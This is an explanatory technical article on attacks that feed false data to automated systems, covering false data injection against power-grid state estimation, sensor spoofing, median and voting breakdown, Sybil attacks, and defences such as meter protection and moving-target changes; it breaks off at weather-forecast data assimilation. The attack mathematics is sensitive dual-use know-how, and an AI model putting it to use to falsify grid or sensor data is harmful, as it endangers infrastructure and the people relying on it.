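# Adversarial manipulation of model outputs that automated systems treat as ground truth

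## How automated systems come to act on a model's output

An automated system is a machine or program that acts without a person deciding each time. A heating controller opens a valve based on the temperature of a room, navigation software reroutes a car based on the speed of traffic, and a betting site pays the holders of a winning contract based on yesterday's weather at an airport. Often the system has no direct access to the fact it depends on, so it uses a model output, which here means any value that people or software inferred, aggregated or compiled instead of observing it directly, such as an estimate, a forecast, a map, a price or a summary. If nothing checks that value before the system acts, anyone who can change the value can change the action without needing a password or altering the system's code.

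Five steps lead from the fact to the action:

world → measurement or report → model output → decision rule → action

In traffic navigation, the world is a road with cars on it. Phones in the cars report their positions, and a server combines the reports into an estimated travel time for the road, which is the model output. The decision rule, the fixed step that turns this output into an action, is to compare the estimates for all possible routes and pick the quickest. The action is the car taking that route. An estimate of forty minutes has the same effect on the rule even if the road is empty. The output of one chain can also be an input to another. A weather forecast, for example, is an input to the software a power company uses to plan the next day's generation.

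### Why act on an estimate at all

Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry, in *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems*, describe control systems as computer-based systems that monitor and control physical processes. Monitoring is limited to what sensors can measure, which excludes many quantities. No instrument can measure tomorrow's temperature, and a program that lends money against digital assets cannot look up market prices itself, so it relies on an outside service to supply them.

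Other quantities can be observed, but not quickly or cheaply enough. In the early days of remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites, scientists at Purdue University compared water temperatures taken at the surface with readings from an infrared scanner flown overhead. Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, reported that a gap of even two hours between the two measurements was critical. Direct observations go out of date, and repeating them everywhere every two hours would be too expensive.

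Some questions have no single correct answer that can be observed. *Inferring the ground truth through crowdsourcing* (2018) gives the example of how scenic a place is, and cites the difficulty of obtaining a universally valid truth as a reason researchers turn to crowds.

Acting on an estimate is therefore usually sensible. The estimate may even be more accurate than the nearest direct reading, because it draws on many observations and a single instrument can be badly placed.

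### Two senses of "ground truth"

The phrase "ground truth" once meant what an estimate was checked against. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traced it through dictionaries and declassified CIA files to military aerial reconnaissance. A report from February 1964 defines it in a footnote as "determining the actual state of terrestrial surface environment" in support of airborne sensors. Another document from that month gives a long list of what this involved, including hourly weather reports for the day before the flight, photographs of the target, and airport logs. In this observational sense, ground truth is what people know by direct observation, independently of the estimate being checked. *Ground Truth Sampling and LANDSAT Accuracy Assessment*, which concerns satellite surveys of possible sites for nuclear power plants, says the key factor in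 any accuracy assessment is the method of determining the truth independently of the satellite data.

In the operational sense, ground truth is the value that a system acts on, or that engineers score a model against, without checking it further. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes a "strictly operational definition" under which the truth is whatever the labellers labelled. It also cites a study of Google's advertising business in which the company's own algorithmic models serve as the ground truth for judging whether advertisements worked. The looser usage dates back to at least 1971, when Hoffer complained that collection errors had sometimes made "ground truth" data false, and that people applied the name to interpretations of aerial photographs. In Woodhouse's view, the phrase was only ever a colloquial name for what measurement standards call an "accepted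 reference value", the value from whichever method people consider least uncertain.

Problems arise when people treat an operational value as an observation. Weather research provides a well-documented example that involves no deception. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that scientists produce by running a forecasting model over past decades while correcting it with historical observations. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a standard test for AI weather models, uses ERA5 as ground truth and states that ERA5 is a model simulation kept close to observations. ERA5 represents large-scale winds and temperatures high in the atmosphere well and surface conditions less well, and the benchmark treats its own rainfall scores as placeholders. ERA5's values near the ground are also averages over a grid cell, as *WeatherReal* (2024) points out, so they are bound to be somewhat wrong at any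 particular spot.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, requires participants to train the AI component on ERA5 alone and then scores every output against ERA5. Scoring against raw station readings would avoid using the same dataset for both, but stations are sparse in some regions, vary in quality and may not represent the grid cell around them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) repeated part of its evaluation with a second reference and got broadly consistent results. This is only partly reassuring, because the second reference came from the European forecasting centre's current model and ERA5 from an earlier version of it, so the two could share errors.

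These researchers state the caveats, but caveats tend to get lost when data change hands. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a widely used mushroom dataset compiled in 1981 from a field guide. The compiler labeled mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, a sensible precaution for anyone eating them. But he kept no record of which ones they were, and machine-learning researchers have treated the two labels as the truth ever since. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) used simulations to show that errors in reference data can also make a classifier's apparent accuracy differ greatly from its real accuracy.

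A stranger case is an island. In October 2012 the research ship *Southern Surveyor* crossed a part of the Coral Sea where Google Earth and several scientific data sets showed "Sandy Island", 25 kilometres long and 5 wide. The crew saw open water, and their sonar found no depth of less than about 1,300 metres along the ship's track. Seton, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Obituary*, reconstructed the error. A whaling ship reported an island in 1876, and a British Admiralty chart of 1908 carried it. French hydrographers removed it from their charts in 1974 and Australian ones in 1985. It survived elsewhere because, as GEBCO's *"Disappearance" of Sandy Island* explains, somebody had digitised its position from a chart into a coastline database called the World Vector Shoreline. (GEBCO is an international project that maps the sea floor, and its own terrain model included the island.)

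Compilers of other data sets then used that coastline as a mask to separate land from water before processing satellite measurements. Sea-surface temperatures were missing over Sandy Island because the mask had removed them. One terrain model gave the island a height of one metre, and another gave it two. When the news broke, some scientists argued that the island had to be real because it appeared in so many global data sets, but every trace came from the same coastline. A report had become a model output that was then used as ground truth, and experts had cited copies of that output as independent observations. Nobody had been trying to deceive them, yet it took a ship to settle the matter.

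### Where an attacker can enter

Someone who is trying can enter the chain at five points:

- The world next to the sensor: someone warms the air around a thermometer, which was the suspicion over a temperature sensor in Paris.
- The report: a ship's transmitter broadcasts a position where the ship is not. Spoofing is the general name for sending false signals or reports that a receiver accepts as authentic.
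- The number of reporters: one person poses as many drivers and produces a fake traffic jam on an empty road. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.
- The published output: someone edits an online map that other programs read.
- The data on which developers trained a model: someone plants mislabelled pictures in a collection from which an image classifier will learn.

The evidence in the following sections mainly concerns the first four. They require no access to the model's development, and the attacker can choose when to act. Tampering with training data happens earlier and has a large literature. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the stage of the model's life cycle.

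The protections that can help depend on where the attack enters the system. A cryptographic signature can show that a report came from a particular thermometer and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't help when an attacker warms the air around the thermometer, because the thermometer still reports the temperature of that air accurately. The error occurs when the system infers the temperature over the city from the temperature at the sensor.

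### Why defences against accidents fail against attackers

Engineers have long defended systems against bad data, mostly on the assumption that the data go bad by accident. A hypothetical greenhouse shows how far that assumption holds. Its controller opens the roof vents when the average reading of three thermometers exceeds 25 °C, and its designer has used all three of the usual kinds of defence.

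Validation means checking an input or output against rules, physics or another source before acting on it. For example, the controller rejects any reading above 60 °C. Redundancy means using several sources for one quantity, so that one false source does not decide the result, which is why there are three thermometers. Anomaly detection means flagging data that differ from past behaviour or a model's predictions. The controller ignores any thermometer whose reading is more than 2 degrees from the median of the three.

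Suppose one thermometer drifts upwards by a tenth of a degree each week. For months this does little harm, because an error of 1.5 degrees in one instrument moves the average by only half a degree, and on most days the greenhouse is far from 25 °C. After about twenty weeks the drift passes the limit and the controller stops using the instrument. Two failures at once would be worse, but they are rare. If each thermometer has a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others, the chance that at least two fail on the same day is about 3 × (1/1000)², or three in a million.

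An attacker who wants the vents open on a cold day, when the greenhouse is at 24.5 °C, can warm one thermometer by 1.9 degrees. It then reads 26.4 °C, which is within 2 degrees of the middle reading, so the controller keeps it. The average is (24.5 + 24.5 + 26.4) / 3, or about 25.1 °C, and the vents open. The drifting thermometer had the same error in its nineteenth week and probably did no damage, but the attacker can choose a day when opening the vents will do harm.

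The designer could use the middle reading instead of the average, so that one warm thermometer has no effect. If the attacker then warms two thermometers to 30 °C, the middle reading becomes 30 °C and the controller discards the only correct reading as an anomaly. The figure of three in a million applies only to errors with separate causes, and here the attacker caused both.

The defences still helped. When the controller used the average, an attacker who could reach one thermometer and wanted to stay under the limit could shift the result by less than 0.7 degrees, which is too little to be useful to him when the greenhouse is at 20 °C. When the controller uses the middle reading, he has to reach a second thermometer. Defences of this kind limit the attacker's options and make attacks harder, but how much they do so in real systems has to be measured.

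Unlike a fault, an attacker has an aim, can coordinate many false values and is not directly bound by the physics of the process, according to *Secure Control Systems* (Teixeira, Sou and colleagues, 2015). Engineers assume that simultaneous faults do not collude. The older literature on fault-tolerant control considers mainly generic or accidental faults, according to *Control-Theoretic Methods for Cyberphysical Security* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2015). Computer security reached the same distinction through cryptography. In *Programming Satan’s Computer*, Anderson and Needham compared their task to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

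Customers of a prepaid electricity system bought tokens that carried credit to their home meters. The designers protected the amount of credit against forgery but not the tariff code, so a token with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour kept a meter running almost for ever. The meter correctly applied the tariff on the token, but nobody had checked that tariff.

How much an attacker can do depends on what he knows. A white-box attacker knows the target model's structure and parameters, and can calculate which change to the input will move the output furthest. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it, as the man in the greenhouse did when he stopped at 1.9 degrees. The two kinds of knowledge are separate, so someone may have a complete copy of a forecasting model without knowing which reports its operators discard.

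### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A mathematical proof can show that no check of a certain type will ever detect a certain attack. The proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, but whether a given power grid or map meets them has to be checked empirically. In laboratory experiments, researchers change an input by a known amount and measure how far the output moves. These experiments often assume the attacker has white-box knowledge, which a real attacker may not have.

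Field tests on live services remove that doubt, because the false input has to get past whatever filters the operator runs, including secret ones. But a success only shows that the attack worked on that service on that date, and the operator may have changed the filters soon afterwards. Monitoring and transaction records from deployed systems cover far more events, including real losses, but they may not show intent, since a broken transmitter and a deliberate false signal can leave the same trace. An investigation can establish intent, and sometimes who was responsible and why, but it covers only one incident, and only if somebody noticed it.

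Trials of defences need the most careful reading because a detection rate holds only for the attacks tested. If the attackers in a trial knew nothing of the defence, the measured rate is at best an upper limit on the rate against attackers who adapt to it, since they can still use the same attacks and will use better ones if they find them.

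## Proofs: what consistency checks and majority votes cannot detect

The best-known proof about undetectable false data comes from the electricity grid. A grid's control centre needs to know the voltage at every substation, including its phase angle, which is how far the alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a chosen reference point. Differences in phase angle drive power along the lines. Meters can often measure the size of a voltage directly, but the control centre has to infer the angles from other readings (Bi and Zhang, 2013, *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*). Engineers call this inference "state estimation". The programs that plan, for example, how much each power station should generate use the result as ground truth.

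### The residual test

Engineers often use a simplified description of the grid, the DC model, in which the power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. All the readings then fit into one equation:

z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of n unknown angles, z is the list of m meter readings, and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H has a row for each meter and a column for each angle. Its entries depend on which lines exist and their electrical properties. There are normally more meters than unknown angles, and the surplus is the control centre's redundancy.

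Because of the errors, no set of angles fits all the readings exactly. The control centre therefore takes the weighted least-squares estimate, the set of angles that makes the squared differences between actual and predicted readings as small as possible in total:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a diagonal matrix that gives accurate meters more weight. The residuals, z − Hx̂, are the differences between the measurements and the values that the fitted model predicts for them. To test for bad data, the computer divides each residual by its meter's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so engineers can set a threshold that it exceeds by chance only, say, 5% of the time. Some satellite-navigation receivers use a similar residual test.

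A grid of three substations in a triangle is enough to show how the test works. One substation is the reference point, with an angle of zero, and the other two have angles x₁ and x₂ in arbitrary units. A meter on each line measures the power flowing along it, and the three readings should be x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The rows of H are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). If the true state is (2, 1), the error-free readings are (2, 1, 1).

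| What the attacker adds | Readings | Estimated state | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 to the first meter | (3, 1, 1) | (8/3, 4/3) | (1/3, −1/3, −1/3) |
| 1 to the first and third meters | (3, 1, 2) | (3, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

Suppose each meter has a standard deviation of 0.1. Changing the first meter alone gives a test value of about 33, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the alarm goes off. All three residuals have the same size, so the engineers still can't tell which meter is wrong. Changing the first and third meters together gives a test value of zero because the readings agree perfectly, but the estimate of x₁ is wrong by one unit.

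This grid has three meters and two unknowns, so the only consistency check is whether the first reading minus the second equals the third. Any false readings that satisfy this equation will pass.

### The proof

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same weakness exists in every grid under the DC model. Suppose an attacker chooses a list of errors c, one for each angle, and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

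(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c

so every angle moves by exactly the amount the attacker chose. The new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

and these are the old residuals. If the honest readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, whatever the threshold. In the triangle, choosing c = (1, 0) gives a = (1, 0, 1), the attack in the last row of the table. The authors called this false data injection: changing several measurements together so that the estimate moves and the residuals stay small.

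Engineers had known for decades that bad readings could come in groups. Early methods removed the reading with the largest residual and ran the estimate again, which worked for isolated faults. Later methods handled correlated errors, where a good meter can have the largest residual. But as Liu and his colleagues pointed out, these methods still relied on the size of the residuals to detect errors, and if that step finds nothing, the later steps never run.

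A better test of the same readings would not help either. Since z + Hc = H(x + c) + e, the false readings are the same as those uncompromised meters with the same errors would send if the angles were x + c. *Distributed Estimation via Iterative Projections with Application to Power Network Monitoring* (2011) gives the same explanation: the false data correspond to another valid state of the network. To distinguish that state from the true one, the control centre needs information from outside the readings. It might know, for example, which states are plausible on a weekday afternoon. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), a longer journal version under the same title, cites a proposal by other researchers to use such prior knowledge.

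A consistency check might also use the system's previous state. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, studied a changing system with a Kalman filter, which predicts each new state from the last one and corrects the prediction with the latest measurements. Their attacker controls some of the sensors and, to destabilise the system, must design false readings carefully enough to get past its failure detector.

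The theorem describes a perfect attack, but an attacker can also use an imperfect one that keeps the test value below the threshold, which has to leave room for ordinary meter errors. In the triangle, if the other readings are exact, the first meter alone can read up to about 0.34 units too high before the test value reaches 3.84. An error of that size moves the estimate of x₁ by about 0.23. Liu and colleagues call this a generalised false data injection attack. They proved that when the attacker's meters allow no perfect attack, the error he can cause this way has an upper limit proportional to the unused room below the threshold. When the meters do allow a perfect attack, the error has no mathematical limit.

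### How many meters an attacker needs, and how many a defender must protect

An attacker who controls only k of the m meters must leave the other m − k unchanged, so the entry in Hc for each of those meters must be zero. This puts m − k conditions on c. If m − k is less than n, the number of unknown angles, some non-zero c satisfies them all. An attack therefore exists whenever k is greater than m − n, regardless of which meters the attacker controls. In the triangle, m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough.

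The defender can use the same argument. If he protects the first two meters of the triangle, the attacker needs c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 0, so no attack is possible. If he protects the first and third, the attacker needs c₁ = 0 and c₁ − c₂ = 0, which again forces both errors to zero. Protecting the second and third also works. Any two of these meters determine the whole state, so the attacker cannot change the state without contradicting them. Protecting a single meter is not enough. If only the first is secure, for example, the attacker can still add 1 to the second and subtract 1 from the third.

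In *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010), Bobba and colleagues showed the general result that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. Such a set is just large enough to determine every unknown. They also considered protection in which the operator can independently verify some of the state variables.

A basic set has as many meters as unknowns, which Bi and Zhang put at up to several hundred in a large system. An operator who cannot afford to protect that many meters may want to protect only the most important substations. Bi and Zhang proved that a group of angles is safe if and only if the protected readings determine those angles. Their five-station example shows why the choice of meters matters. Station 1 is the reference. Lines 1–2, 2–4, 3–5 and 4–5 have meters, and two more meters measure the net power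 entering the grid at stations 3 and 4.

Suppose the operator secures the meters on lines 3–5 and 4–5. An attacker can then raise the angles at stations 3, 4 and 5 by the same amount. The flows on those two lines depend only on differences between these angles, so they stay the same, and the attacker needs to falsify only the other readings that change. The two secure meters therefore protect no angle. Securing the meters on lines 1–2 and 2–4 instead protects the angles at stations 2 and 4, because those two meters form a chain back to the reference point. Securing all four line meters protects every angle.

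Finding the cheapest set of meters for a chosen group of substations is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Bi and Zhang report that one of their earlier algorithms could take years on a grid with 57 stations. Their approximate method solved a 300-station case in seconds, while the exact one might take days.

These theorems assume that the protection on a meter works. Bi and Zhang mention guards, video monitoring and tamper-proof communication as ways to provide it. The theorems also assume that the operator's H is correct, but the control centre builds H from reports about which lines are connected, and an attacker may be able to falsify those reports too. Bo (2025), in *A Review of Detection, Evolution, and Data Reconstruction Strategies*, treats attacks on this topology information as a separate category.

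### Simulations on test grids

The condition k > m − n guarantees that an attack exists whichever k meters the attacker controls. In the largest test system that Liu and his co-authors used, which has 300 stations and 1,122 meters, this means controlling more than 800 meters. An attacker will look for the most useful meters, however, and so may need fewer.

In their 2011 paper, Liu and colleagues measured the difference on five standard IEEE test systems. They extracted H from a public software package and simulated attacks under the DC model. When the attacker controlled a random 30% of the meters, he could cause some undetected error in about 60% of trials on the 300-station system and about 10% on the 118-station system. When he could choose the meters, he needed four on each of the five systems, which ranged from 9 to 300 stations. On the largest, an ordinary computer found the four meters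 in about a tenth of a second.

The reason is that each substation connects to only a few neighbours, so most entries of H are zero. In the 300-station system, at least one angle affects only four readings. The attacker can falsify those four together, and the readings from the other 1,118 meters do not depend on that angle.

More precise aims require more meters:

| Attacker's aim in the 300-station system | Meters he must falsify, out of 1,122 |
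|---|---|
| any error in any angle | 4 |
| a chosen error in one chosen angle, others may change | at most 27 |
| a chosen error in one chosen angle, others unchanged | about 10 for a typical angle, always fewer than 40 |
| chosen errors in ten angles, others may change | 60 to 140 |
| chosen errors in ten angles, others unchanged | 55 to 140 |

The 60 in the fourth row looks odd next to the 55 in the fifth, because letting the other angles change should never make the attacker's job harder. The likely cause is that the freer attacks were found with an approximate search, which can miss the easiest attack.

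The simulations also covered attackers who cannot choose their meters and want to change one angle without affecting the others. This was much more restrictive. With 700 randomly selected meters out of 1,122, the attacker could do this for only 13 to 16 of the angles.

For good-enough attacks that stay below the threshold, the paper assumed the attacker controlled at most 10% of the meters and calculated the largest possible error. In the 118-station system, the error never exceeded 0.7 for any angle. In the 300-station system, it was 2 or less for about 90% of angles and reached 8.5 for a few. These figures depend on a threshold chosen for illustration, so the comparison between angles is more informative than the values themselves.

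These results support the claim that a grid whose H is sparse can be attacked through only a few meters. They are weaker evidence about real operations, because the four smaller systems represent parts of a Midwestern American grid as it was in the early 1960s, and the simulated attacker knows H perfectly, reaches every meter he wants and faces no human operator.

### What the attacker has to know

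Liu and colleagues raised most of the objections themselves. The attacker needs H, and a grid's configuration changes frequently because of daily maintenance and unexpected outages. Normally only the control centres, which companies guard closely, have the current configuration. In the 2009 report, Liu and colleagues suggested that an attacker could get H by breaking into the control centre, but an intruder who gets that far may have simpler ways to do harm.

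The attacker may not need to steal it, though. Every honest set of readings has the form Hx plus some noise, and x changes with demand over the day, so he can learn what H allows by watching the readings. Suppose he records the triangle's meters twice and gets (2, 1, 1) and later (3, 1, 2). Both records fit H, so their difference, (1, 0, 1), fits it too. That difference is the undetectable attack from before, and he has found it without knowing anything about lines or angles.

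In practice the meters are noisy, so a single difference between two records would include measurement errors. Statistical methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, can extract the pattern from many records. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) lists work on such blind attacks and on attacks with incomplete network information. The distinction was standard by 2023, when Irfan, Sadighian and colleagues, in *False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids*, compared earlier surveys by whether they covered attackers with full, partial or zero knowledge.

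An attacker who learns from data needs access to meters or communication lines before the attack begins, so that he can see the readings. He learns only the kinds of change that occur while he is watching. He also can't tell from a pattern in the readings which substation each part of it belongs to, so causing some error is easier than causing a chosen one. Bo describes a method for inferring a grid's topology and parameters from measurements and notes that the method needs long-term observation.

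That suggests a defence, called moving-target defence, in which the operator changes the grid's parameters before the attacker has learned them. Some devices can alter how easily a line carries power. The operator knows the new setting and updates H, so an attack built on the old H won't be consistent with the new one.

How well this works depends on the size of the change. Suppose the operator of the triangle makes the third line carry 20% more power for the same difference in angle. If the angles stay at (2, 1) for simplicity, the unaltered readings are now (2, 1, 1.2). The old attack turns them into (3, 1, 2.2), but a consistent third reading would be 2.4. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the test value is about 1, well below 3.84, and the attack usually gets through. If the line instead carries twice its original power, the test value rises to about 11 and the alarm goes off.

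Changing the third line by any amount cannot catch an attack that adds 1 to the first and second readings and nothing to the third. Both angles rise together, so no extra power flows between them and the third line's properties make no difference. The operator can catch this attack by also altering one of the other lines, but he can't catch every attack in a grid this small. The undetectable attacks under the old H form a plane in three-dimensional space, the ones under the new H form another plane through the same point, and two such planes always share at least a line. In general, some of the old attacks will survive unless there are at least twice as many meters as unknown angles. The 300-station system has more than twice as many, so the count doesn't rule out a complete defence there, but it doesn't guarantee one either. Even if some attacks survive, an attacker who doesn't know about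 the change could only choose one of them by luck.

### Grids that are not linear

The other technical objection is that the DC model only approximates real power flows, which obey the non-linear equations used in the full AC model. Liu and colleagues accepted that attacks based on the DC model might therefore have limited effect on large systems. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) made a similar complaint about some of the early defences, which researchers had also developed only for the DC model.

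The proof survives in a modified form. Write the AC model as z = h(x) + e, where h is a non-linear function. If the attacker adds a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂), the residuals at the false state are

z + a − h(x̂ + c) = z − h(x̂)

the same as before. An estimator that finds the best fit can only do as well as this or better, so the false readings still pass.

In the non-linear case, however, a depends on the current state x̂ as well as on c, so the attacker has to know at least the part of the state that he wants to falsify. In the linear case a depends only on c, and he can prepare it in advance. For example, if a meter reads the square of a quantity, he must add 5 to the reading to make 2 look like 3, but 7 to make 3 look like 4.

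The other change is that the estimator searches for its answer step by step and may stop somewhere other than the false state the intruder intends. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021), which addresses both technical objections together, therefore distinguishes between that intended state and the one the estimator reaches after the attack.

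An attacker who uses a linear approximation leaves an error that grows with the size of the falsification. Suppose one meter reads a quantity directly, another reads its square, and the true value is 2. Near 2, the linear approximation adds 4 to the square for each unit added to the value. To fake a value of 2.1, the attacker makes the meters read 2.1 and 4.4. The correct square is 4.41, so the mismatch is only 0.01. To fake a value of 3, he makes them read 3 and 8. The correct square is 9, so the mismatch is 1, a hundred times larger for a falsification ten times the size. Non-linearity therefore protects best against large falsifications that rely on a linear approximation.

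At least one experiment went beyond the standard test systems. Bi and Zhang cite a test of a state-of-the-art estimator of the kind control centres use, in which false data caused an error of more than 50% in a value without setting off the bad-data alarm. Industrial software can therefore have the weakness, but the test did not establish whether anyone could get the false data into a working grid.

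### Whether it has happened

No one has publicly confirmed a case in which false data injection misled the state estimator of a working grid. Bo introduces the subject with a timeline of real cyber attacks, including Stuxnet at Iranian nuclear facilities in 2010, the BlackEnergy attack on the Ukrainian grid in 2015 and an attack on an American wind farm in 2017. In the timeline, Bo identifies none of them as false data injection against state estimation, and some of the targets, such as the oil company Saudi Aramco, were not grids.

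Bo also explains why such an attack would be difficult. Control centres have strict security, and he considers an attack on the communication channels extremely unlikely where the power company uses its own fibre-optic network. Public communication networks are weaker, as are the devices at the edge of the grid, whose designers cared more about control than about network security. Human operators are another obstacle because they usually take part in decisions and experienced ones may notice something strange, as Liu and colleagues noted in 2011. Their first report had warned of possible catastrophic consequences, but the journal version concluded that the attacks are strictly limited by real-world constraints and pose no immediate threat.

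The lack of confirmed cases is evidence that these attacks are rare or unattractive to attackers. It is weaker evidence than it would be for a crime like burglary, because after a successful attack, the records investigators would check first look normal.

### Voting: the mean and the median

Many automated systems have no equations connecting different quantities and simply combine several readings of the same one. This is the simplest case of z = Hx + e, with one unknown and an H that is a single column of ones. A perfect false data injection would then have to shift every reading by the same amount, so it is much harder to tamper undetected with five thermometers in one room than with a grid. But the attacker doesn't need to avoid detection if the system acts on the combined number without checking whether the readings agree.

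Suppose the five thermometers read 19.8, 19.9, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.3 °C. The mean is 20.02 and the median, the middle reading, is 20.0. An attacker makes the last thermometer read 60. The mean rises to almost 28, and a larger false reading would raise it further, without limit. The median is still 20.0. If the attacker makes the lowest thermometer read 60 instead, the median moves to 20.1.

The breakdown point of a statistic such as the mean or median is the smallest share of readings that someone has to replace to push the result arbitrarily far. For the mean of five readings it is one in five, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of readings grows. For the median of five readings it is three in five, and it approaches one half as the number grows. If fewer than half the readings are false, they cannot fill the middle position and every position on one side of it, so the median lies between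 the lowest and highest honest readings.

No rule that treats all sources alike can do better than one half. If five of ten thermometers read 20 and the other five read 60, the room may be at 20 and someone has heated five of them, or it may be at 60 and someone has cooled five. The readings are identical in both cases. The grid proof relied on the same kind of ambiguity, since false readings from one state matched genuine readings from another.

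Below the breakdown point the median limits the damage without removing it. If the attacker falsifies the two lowest thermometers in the example, the median becomes 20.3. That is within the honest range, but a controller that switches something on at 20.2 will switch it on. The room for manipulation is as wide as the disagreement between honest sources, which is small for thermometers in one room and can be large for prices on different exchanges. (Averaging a price over time is a separate protection, because it makes the attacker keep the false price going for longer.)

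As with the greenhouse thermometers, the guarantee holds only if the sources are independent. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of controlling any given source. With five independent sources, the chance that he controls at least three is about 0.9%. If all five get their figure from the same supplier, he only has to control that supplier, and the chance is 10% again. The median cannot show that the sources share a supplier, since five copies of one number look like unanimous agreement, as the data sets with Sandy Island did.

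### Why a system cannot simply count its participants

Sources on the internet are a harder problem because an attacker can also fake how many there are. A median of a thousand reports is safe against 499 liars, but one person with 1,001 accounts outvotes all the honest participants. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the paper that gave this attack its name, Douceur examined whether a system can prevent it by itself.

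Douceur distinguishes between an entity, such as a real computer with an owner, and an identity, the name under which it appears to others. Participants see only messages, so they see only identities. He assumes conditions that favor the defender: every message arrives within a limited time, nobody can block anyone else's messages, and cryptography works. Signatures prevent anyone from taking over another participant's identity, but they don't ensure that two identities belong to different entities, a question he says earlier research had mostly neglected.

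Without a trusted authority, a participant can learn that two others are distinct only by giving them a task that one entity could not do alone. The task can use up communication capacity, storage or computing power. For example, each newcomer might have to solve a mathematical puzzle within a time limit, where the solution takes long to find and a moment to check. Douceur proved two limits on this approach:

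- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can present ρ identities, rounded down. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so one that is 20 times as powerful can pass it 20 times and outvote 19 honest participants.
- All identities have to take the test at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker passes it under one name, frees his computer and takes it again under the next, as often as he likes.

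Storage tests partly get around the second limit. A participant can repeatedly ask others for parts of the data they promised to hold, and so catch an attacker later. But the test is assumed to fill most of an honest participant's storage, which leaves little space for useful work.

A system can also let established participants vouch for new ones. But if a newcomer needs vouchers from ten accepted identities, ten colluding attackers can vouch for any number of fake identities. A single attacker with eleven times the minimum resources of a participant can do the same by first passing the direct test under ten names, then using those ten to vouch for the rest. If 100 honest participants run their tests at different times, an attacker with only the minimum resources can present a different identity to each group of ten and collect ten identities, each with enough vouchers.

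The number of fake identities is therefore limited only if all participants have nearly equal resources, they all test one another at the same time, and each identity needs more vouchers than there are attackers. Douceur concluded that these conditions are unreasonable to assume and impractical to create in a large system. His conclusion is a judgement about real networks, not a theorem, though it's hard to imagine millions of phones and servers having equal power and all being tested at once.

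The alternative is an authority that gives each entity exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found this to be the most commonly cited solution, and describes it as the only one that could eliminate the attack completely. But it also notes that Douceur gave no method to ensure that each entity gets only one certificate. In practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and the authority has to discover and cancel lost or stolen identities. Some systems depend on an authority implicitly. Douceur's example was a storage network that identified computers by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates them. A proposed privacy feature that let computers change their addresses would have removed much of the protection this gave.

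A company that runs a navigation service is a kind of central authority, so the impossibility result does not strictly apply to it. It could require a passport from every driver, but it would lose most of them. Services that accept anyone with a phone have chosen to remain partly open to fake identities, and fake vehicles on a traffic map are one result. Even a perfect authority could establish only that a thousand reports came from a thousand people, who could still be wrong or lying.

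### From possibility to cost

Douceur's resource tests come closest to measuring how much computing an attack would take. If each identity requires a certain amount, an attacker can multiply that by the number of identities he needs and compare the total with what he hopes to gain. The designer can make the same calculation and raise the requirement, although honest participants with weak machines will have to meet it too.

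The grid theorem's figure of four meters doesn't reflect how hard each meter is to compromise, so a meter in a locked box outside a building counts the same as one behind the fence of a guarded substation. The theorem also leaves out the chance that an operator looks twice at a strange estimate, and the damage if nobody does. Teixeira and colleagues treat the security of control systems as a problem of quantitative risk management, which requires estimates of these quantities. An engineer has to get them from experiments and from the record of real systems.

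## Laboratory attacks on weather forecasts and traffic-signal control

Attacks on weather forecasting are easy to study because several of the best AI weather models are public. A researcher can run the same forecast with original data and again with altered data, without affecting anyone. Attacks on traffic signals are harder to study because researchers may not jam a real junction for an experiment, but they can connect real control software to simulated traffic.

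### From observations to a global grid

A forecast has to start from the present state of the atmosphere, but stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites measure only some quantities, in some places, at various times. A global model needs a value for every quantity at every point of a regular grid at a single moment. A grid with points a quarter of a degree apart has 721 × 1,440 points, just over a million.

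Data assimilation is the calculation that fills this grid. It combines new observations with the background, which is the previous forecast for the same moment. One common form looks for the state x that minimises

(x − x_b)ᵀB⁻¹(x − x_b) + (y − Hx)ᵀR⁻¹(y − Hx)

Here x_b is the background, y is the list of observations, and H converts a state into the readings that the instruments should give in that state. B and R describe the expected errors of the background and the observations. The second term is the weighted sum of squares that power companies use to estimate the state of a grid. The first term is new, and it lets the calculation work even though there are far fewer observations than unknowns. The solution, called the analysis, is

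x_a = x_b + K(y − Hx_b)

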